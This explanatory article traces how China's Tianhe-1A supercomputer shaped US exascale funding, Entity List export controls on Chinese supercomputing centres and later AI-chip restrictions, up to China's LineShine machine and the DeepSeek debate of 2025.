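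The planners were mostly worried about electricity. Daniel Hitchcock, the acting head of the programme, told Congress that an exascale machine built with existing technology would draw more than a gigawatt, the output of a small nuclear reactor, and would run for only a few minutes between failures. Tianhe-1A's efficiency supports his power estimate. It performed 635 million operations per second per watt, and at that rate an exascale machine would draw about 1.6 gigawatts. Hitchcock put the cost of power at $1 million per megawatt, which is about right for a year's supply, so the electricity would have cost about $1.6 billion a year. The department's target was 20 megawatts. Meeting it would require computers about 80 times as efficient as Tianhe-1A, which explains why the new money went to memory and processor design.

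The American machines that would overtake Tianhe-1A were also well advanced, and would have been built without the Sputnik speeches. IBM had announced Sequoia, a 20-petaflop computer for Livermore, in early 2009. Argonne's 10-petaflop Mira used the same IBM design, which the department had helped develop in a research project from 2006 to 2010. By June 2012 Sequoia ranked first in the world, Mira third and Tianhe-1A fifth. TOP500 (2012) wrote that China had "briefly" held the top place.

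### What Congress paid for

On 8 November 2011, while Congress was still working on the 2012 budget, 24 senators wrote to Obama asking him to request exascale money again for 2013. Their letter, which AIP's *Senators Urge Continued Support for DOE Exascale Computing Initiative in FY 2013* (2011) prints in full, is the clearest case of American politicians using the lost ranking to ask for money. The senators wrote that the best American machine "was unseated" in November 2010 and now stood third, behind Japan's and China's. They said the country "cannot afford to cede leadership" and should have an exascale computer by 2020.

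Six of the signers were Republicans, so not everyone in the party opposed the spending, though it had been silent on computing in January. Local interest explains at least some of the support, since both senators signed from Tennessee, Illinois, California and New Mexico, the states that are home to the Oak Ridge, Argonne, Livermore and Los Alamos national laboratories.

Congress settled the 2012 budget in December. The computing programme received $442.0 million of the $465.6 million requested, according to AIP's *FY 2012 Appropriation for Department of Energy* (2011), though a later government-wide cut removed another $1.1 million. This was 4.7% more than in 2011, while the Office of Science's total budget grew only 0.6%. The office received $73.4 million of the $91 million requested for exascale work, Datamation's *Europe Outspends U.S. on Exascale Computing* reported. Earl Joseph, an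 analyst at the research firm IDC, called the sum "peanuts", but it was more than twice the $28.2 million that 33rd Square's *Exascale Computing Race Heats Up* (2012) gives for the year before.

The Department of Energy's request for the following year, also titled *Advanced Scientific Computing Research*, gives the enacted figures. Congress funded the largest machines in full and took nearly all of the cuts from scientific software, hardware research and applied mathematics. The software partnerships lost $15.8 million and ended up with less than in 2010. Dongarra had warned in 2010 against neglecting software, and PCAST against neglecting research.

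The legislators who negotiated the final bill called exascale computing crucial to American leadership, but complained that the department had no integrated plan. They made future funding depend on receiving one by 10 February 2012, with a target date, interim milestones, limits on power consumption and a cost for each stage.

The senators' appeal had little visible effect. In February 2012 the Office of Science asked for $68.5 million for exascale work in 2013, less than it had just received, along with $21 million for research on handling very large datasets. That August its director, William Brinkman, told the department's advisers that PCAST and the White House science office, which both advise the president, "are not convinced of the need" for exascale, according to minutes from the Department of Energy (2012). The minutes also describe the programme's original price, $4.5 billion, as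 "not in the cards".

### Japan takes first place

By the time Congress voted, Tianhe-1A had long since lost its place as the world's fastest supercomputer. In June 2011 the K computer, which Fujitsu built for the research institute RIKEN in Kobe, took first place at 8.16 petaflops, more than three times the Chinese machine's speed. K had no GPUs, and Fujitsu designed both its 68,544 processors and the network connecting them. It reached 93% of its peak speed on Linpack, compared with 55% for Tianhe-1A. It was also slightly more energy-efficient, although it drew nearly 10 megawatts.

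Japan had already argued about whether first place was worth the money. At a public budget review in November 2009, the politician Renho asked what was wrong with being second, and the reviewers recommended all but freezing the supercomputer project's funds. Scientists protested, and the government restored most of the money. Tianhe-1A had led the list for seven months, and Congress was still half a year from passing the first American budget written after the machine's unveiling.

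## From rankings to chip controls, 2012 to 2026

China returned to first place in June 2013 with Tianhe-2, which NUDT built for the national supercomputing centre in Guangzhou. It ran Linpack at 33.9 petaflops, 13 times Tianhe-1A's speed and almost twice that of Titan, Jaguar's successor at Oak Ridge. NUDT again designed the network and bought the main processors from America, this time all from Intel. Each of the 16,000 nodes had two Xeons and three Xeon Phis, accelerator chips that did the work Nvidia's GPUs had done in Tianhe-1A. Tianhe-2 led six lists in a row, according to *China's LineShine tops supercomputer ranking with all-CPU architecture* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

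Tianhe-2 was still first when President Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative by executive order on 29 July 2015. The order set a goal of one exaflop, about 100 times the performance of the 10-petaflop machines then in use. The new machine had to reach that speed on a range of government applications, and the order did not mention Linpack. It also called for 15 years of research into what should follow once ordinary chips stopped improving. PCAST had made similar arguments in December 2010, and the Energy Department had been planning exascale machines since 2007. Two years in second place for the United States probably helped the initiative's supporters, but the order does not refer to China, the TOP500 or Tianhe-1A.

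### The Entity List notice of February 2015

Five months before that order, the Commerce Department had considered whether China should be able to buy the chips at all, a question hardly anyone raised in 2010. It used the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which American exports need a licence. The list began as a way to keep goods out of programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and the department later widened it to cover other threats to national security or foreign policy. A committee of officials from several departments adds names by majority vote.

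On 18 February 2015 the department added NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha to the Entity List. The reason given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), was that NUDT had used "U.S.-origin multicores, boards, and (co)processors" to produce Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which "are believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Under the relevant regulation, those activities include research and design as well as testing, so simulating a warhead on a computer would count.

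From that day, Intel, Nvidia and every other seller needed a licence to send the four institutions anything that American export rules covered, even if the institution was only an intermediary. The usual exemptions did not apply. The department said it would judge applications case by case. In the same notice, it applied a stricter policy, a presumption of denial, to seven people and firms it accused of supporting the Haqqani network, a militant group.

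Commerce had already told Intel in 2014 that it needed a licence to keep supplying chips for the two machines, and had then refused its application, eWeek reported. Chinese engineers had been counting on new Intel chips to take Tianhe-2 past 110 petaflops. That planned upgrade probably explains the timing of the notice better than Tianhe-1A does, since the older machine had slipped to 17th place by then.

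The public evidence for nuclear use is thin. The committee may list an organisation only on the basis of "specific and articulable facts", but the notice contains none about what ran on either machine. The suspicion is plausible because NUDT is a military university and China stopped nuclear test explosions in 1996, so its weapons designers presumably rely on simulation, as American designers do. But the work Tianhe-1A's users had publicly described, from oil exploration to animation, was civilian. The officials may have had classified evidence that outsiders cannot check.

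The notice is still the strongest link between Tianhe-1A and later chip controls, because it is a legal document in which the government named the machine and cited its American processors. Feng and Seager had feared that China was overtaking America, but the committee objected to what China might be doing with the machines, regardless of how they ranked.

### China's own processors

The sooner China could make its own chips, the less the refusal would hurt it, but progress was slower than Dongarra had predicted in 2010. Sunway BlueLight, the machine in Jinan that used the ShenWei 1600, ranked 14th in November 2011, but few other Chinese buyers chose Chinese processors. Four years later, 108 of the 109 Chinese systems on the TOP500 had American processors.

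In June 2016, Sunway TaihuLight took first place with 93 petaflops, nearly three times Tianhe-2's speed. It had 40,960 Chinese-designed processors of 260 cores each, which could do arithmetic much faster than they could fetch data. On HPCG, a newer benchmark that depends heavily on memory and the network, TaihuLight reached only 0.4% of its Linpack speed and scored lower than Tianhe-2.

TaihuLight appeared 16 months after the Entity List notice, too soon to be evidence that the ban had backfired. A new processor takes years to design, and TaihuLight's belonged to a family that was already running in Jinan in 2011.

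The Tianhe-2 upgrade is better evidence that controls push China to replace American chips. NUDT would have bought new Intel chips, but the controls prevented it, so the university designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000. The rebuilt machine, Tianhe-2A, kept its old Intel Xeons and reached 61.4 petaflops in June 2018. The controls seem to have delayed NUDT by a few years.

### From a list of buyers to a definition

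In June 2019 the Commerce Department added more names to its list, including Sugon, a leading Chinese maker of supercomputers, three related chip companies, and a military-owned computing institute in Wuxi. It cited their work on exascale computing and the military uses of that work. One of the companies, Higon, was making processors under licence from AMD, so the department was now restricting chip designers as well as supercomputer operators. It also broadened NUDT's entry because the university had kept buying under another name and at other addresses.

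Seven more organisations followed in April 2021, including four national supercomputing centres. Another was Phytium, the Tianjin company that sells the successors to the FT-1000, the Chinese processor in Tianhe-1A's service nodes. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that supercomputing was vital to developing "perhaps almost all" modern weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. Her reasoning could apply to any fast computer in China, regardless of its use.

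The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, has argued that the 2015 controls, which listed buyers by name, stopped direct sales to those institutions but not indirect sales through resellers and front companies. NUDT's second name supports this argument, as does a Wall Street Journal investigation of January 2023. It found that China's main nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained Intel and Nvidia chips at least a dozen times since 2020, although the laboratory had been on the Entity List since 1997.

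In October 2022 the department broadened its controls. It restricted the most powerful AI chips for every buyer in China, and it required a licence for a much wider range of goods if the seller knew they were for a Chinese supercomputer. For the licence requirement, it defined a supercomputer in the Federal Register as a system with a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops in double precision, or 200 in single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

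The definition uses peak speed, which suits export control because a seller can calculate it from a parts list before anyone builds the machine. Tianhe-1A's peak was 4.7 petaflops, less than a twentieth of the threshold. The original Tianhe-2, at 54.9 petaflops, would also have fallen short. TaihuLight, at 125 petaflops, was fast enough to meet the threshold, and Tianhe-2A was barely fast enough.

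The 2022 rule also applied to the organisations behind Tianhe-1A. The department placed 28 organisations already on the Entity List, including NUDT and the Tianjin centre, under stricter terms that also covered chips made abroad with American technology. This part of the rule has a documented link to Tianhe-1A through the 2015 notice. The link does not extend to the rule's most important part, the limits on AI chips, which came from concern about what China's military and security services could do with AI.

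### The controls in late 2026

The regulations still have a section on supercomputers, but most of the debate is now about AI chips. In January 2026 the department relaxed its policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, the same standard it had set for NUDT in 2015. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires, among other conditions, that a laboratory in the United States test the chips and that a seller send China no more than half as many as it ships to American customers.

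The chips must also score below 21,000 on a scale that multiplies speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers used. Each GPU in Tianhe-1A would score about 33, so about 11 chips at the limit would match all 7,168 of them. This comparison slightly overstates the modern chips' advantage, because they get their highest scores with the short, imprecise numbers used in AI, which Linpack does not allow.

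By May 2026 the department had approved 879,868 such chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Approval did not guarantee sales, and in November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay in other countries. The department issued a rule to curb this in November 2026, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify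 their end users. Chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face extra licensing requirements because buyers might pass the chips on. The problem resembles the one CSIS saw in the 2015 controls, except that the chips never have to enter China.

That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". Many in Congress think the controls are still too weak, and some senators want the power to review licences for China.

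### China leaves the ranking and comes back

As these controls grew, the TOP500 became a less complete record of Chinese supercomputing. From 2021 Chinese scientists published results from a new Sunway machine of roughly exascale size, and specialists believed that Tianjin had another, Tianhe-3. Neither appeared on the list. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) dates the end of Chinese submissions to 2023, after years of export controls. Older machines dropped off without replacements, and by November 2026 China had 18 systems to America's 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China's count is less than half what it was in 2010, and it is no longer a good measure of the country's computing power.

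One of the 18, LineShine, is in first place. It entered the list for the first time in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops, ahead of El Capitan at Livermore with 1.809. It belongs to the national centre in Shenzhen, which had third place in 2010 with Nebulae and has been on the Entity List since 2021. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, had earlier helped design Tianhe-2 at NUDT. *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* (Popa, 2026) points out that LineShine has no chips from Nvidia, AMD or Intel. It was still first in November, and TOP500 (2026) reported no other big Chinese system.

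Four Chinese machines have now led the list. The table gives their figures at the time they first did so.

| Machine | First led | Main processors | Measured speed (petaflops) | Measured as share of peak | Power (megawatts) | Measured gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | Intel and Nvidia | 2.57 | 55% | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | Intel | 33.9 | 62% | 17.8 | 1.9 |
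| Sunway TaihuLight | June 2016 | Chinese | 93.0 | 74% | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | Chinese | 2,198 | 80% | 42.2 | 52.1 |

In 2011, the American target of an exaflop for 20 megawatts implied an efficiency of 50 gigaflops per watt. LineShine is just above that level, and El Capitan is higher, at 61. But LineShine also leads on HPCG, with 22.0 petaflops to El Capitan's 17.4, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), so its strong performance is not limited to Linpack.

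*Tech curbs fail to stop China's supercomputing rise* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, argues that American sanctions became "a catalyst for innovation" because Chinese engineers had to rethink the whole design once foreign chips became unreliable. Dongarra, who has no such stake, made a more careful claim. He told Ling (2026), in *China’s LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*, that China could develop technology as good as what exists, or perhaps better, "despite US export controls". China was already aiming for all-Chinese supercomputers in 2011, so the controls can at most have sped up that effort.

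Defenders of the controls see LineShine differently. On a benchmark that allows lower-precision arithmetic and is closer to AI work, it came only fourth, with 7.9 exaflops to El Capitan's 16.7. Experts told Reuters it probably lacks advanced AI chips because the tools for making them are still under American control. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California said China was "hoping we ignore the details". He also thought LineShine would not make the top five if the big cloud companies entered their machines, which most do not. Addison Snell, the analyst who in 2010 had been sure Congress would respond to Tianhe-1A, was surprised only that China had submitted the machine.

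LineShine is strong evidence that withholding American processors no longer stops China from building a leading scientific computer. It is much weaker evidence about AI, where controls on manufacturing tools may matter more and the largest machines are not on the list.

### DeepSeek and the return of the phrase

The Sputnik comparison had already returned in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that came close to the best American ones at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on 2,048 Nvidia chips and put the cost at $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The American investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the release a "wake-up call", the phrase Dongarra had used for Tianhe-1A.

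The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower connections between chips to stay within the limits of the October 2022 rule. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to work around the slow connections. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed or had even helped China, since a Chinese company short of good chips had learned to use them more efficiently. Others pointed out that DeepSeek had depended on American chips that were legal only because the first rule was too loose. The Commerce Department had closed that gap in October 2023.

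Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, argued that the low cost was roughly in line with the normal fall in training costs. He thought the controls were now more important, because a company that can do more with each chip gains more from having many. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said something similar in 2024, when he said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

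The reaction to DeepSeek closely resembled the one in 2010, but Andreessen was referring to the 1957 Sputnik launch, and the people arguing about DeepSeek did not need Tianhe-1A to make their case. Tianhe-1A had excellent hardware and, by Dongarra's account, too little software to make good use of it, whereas DeepSeek had inferior chips and very good software. In 2010 Intel and Nvidia could treat a Chinese success on their chips as advertising, but by 2025 such a success led to an argument over whether Washington should have let them sell the chips at all.
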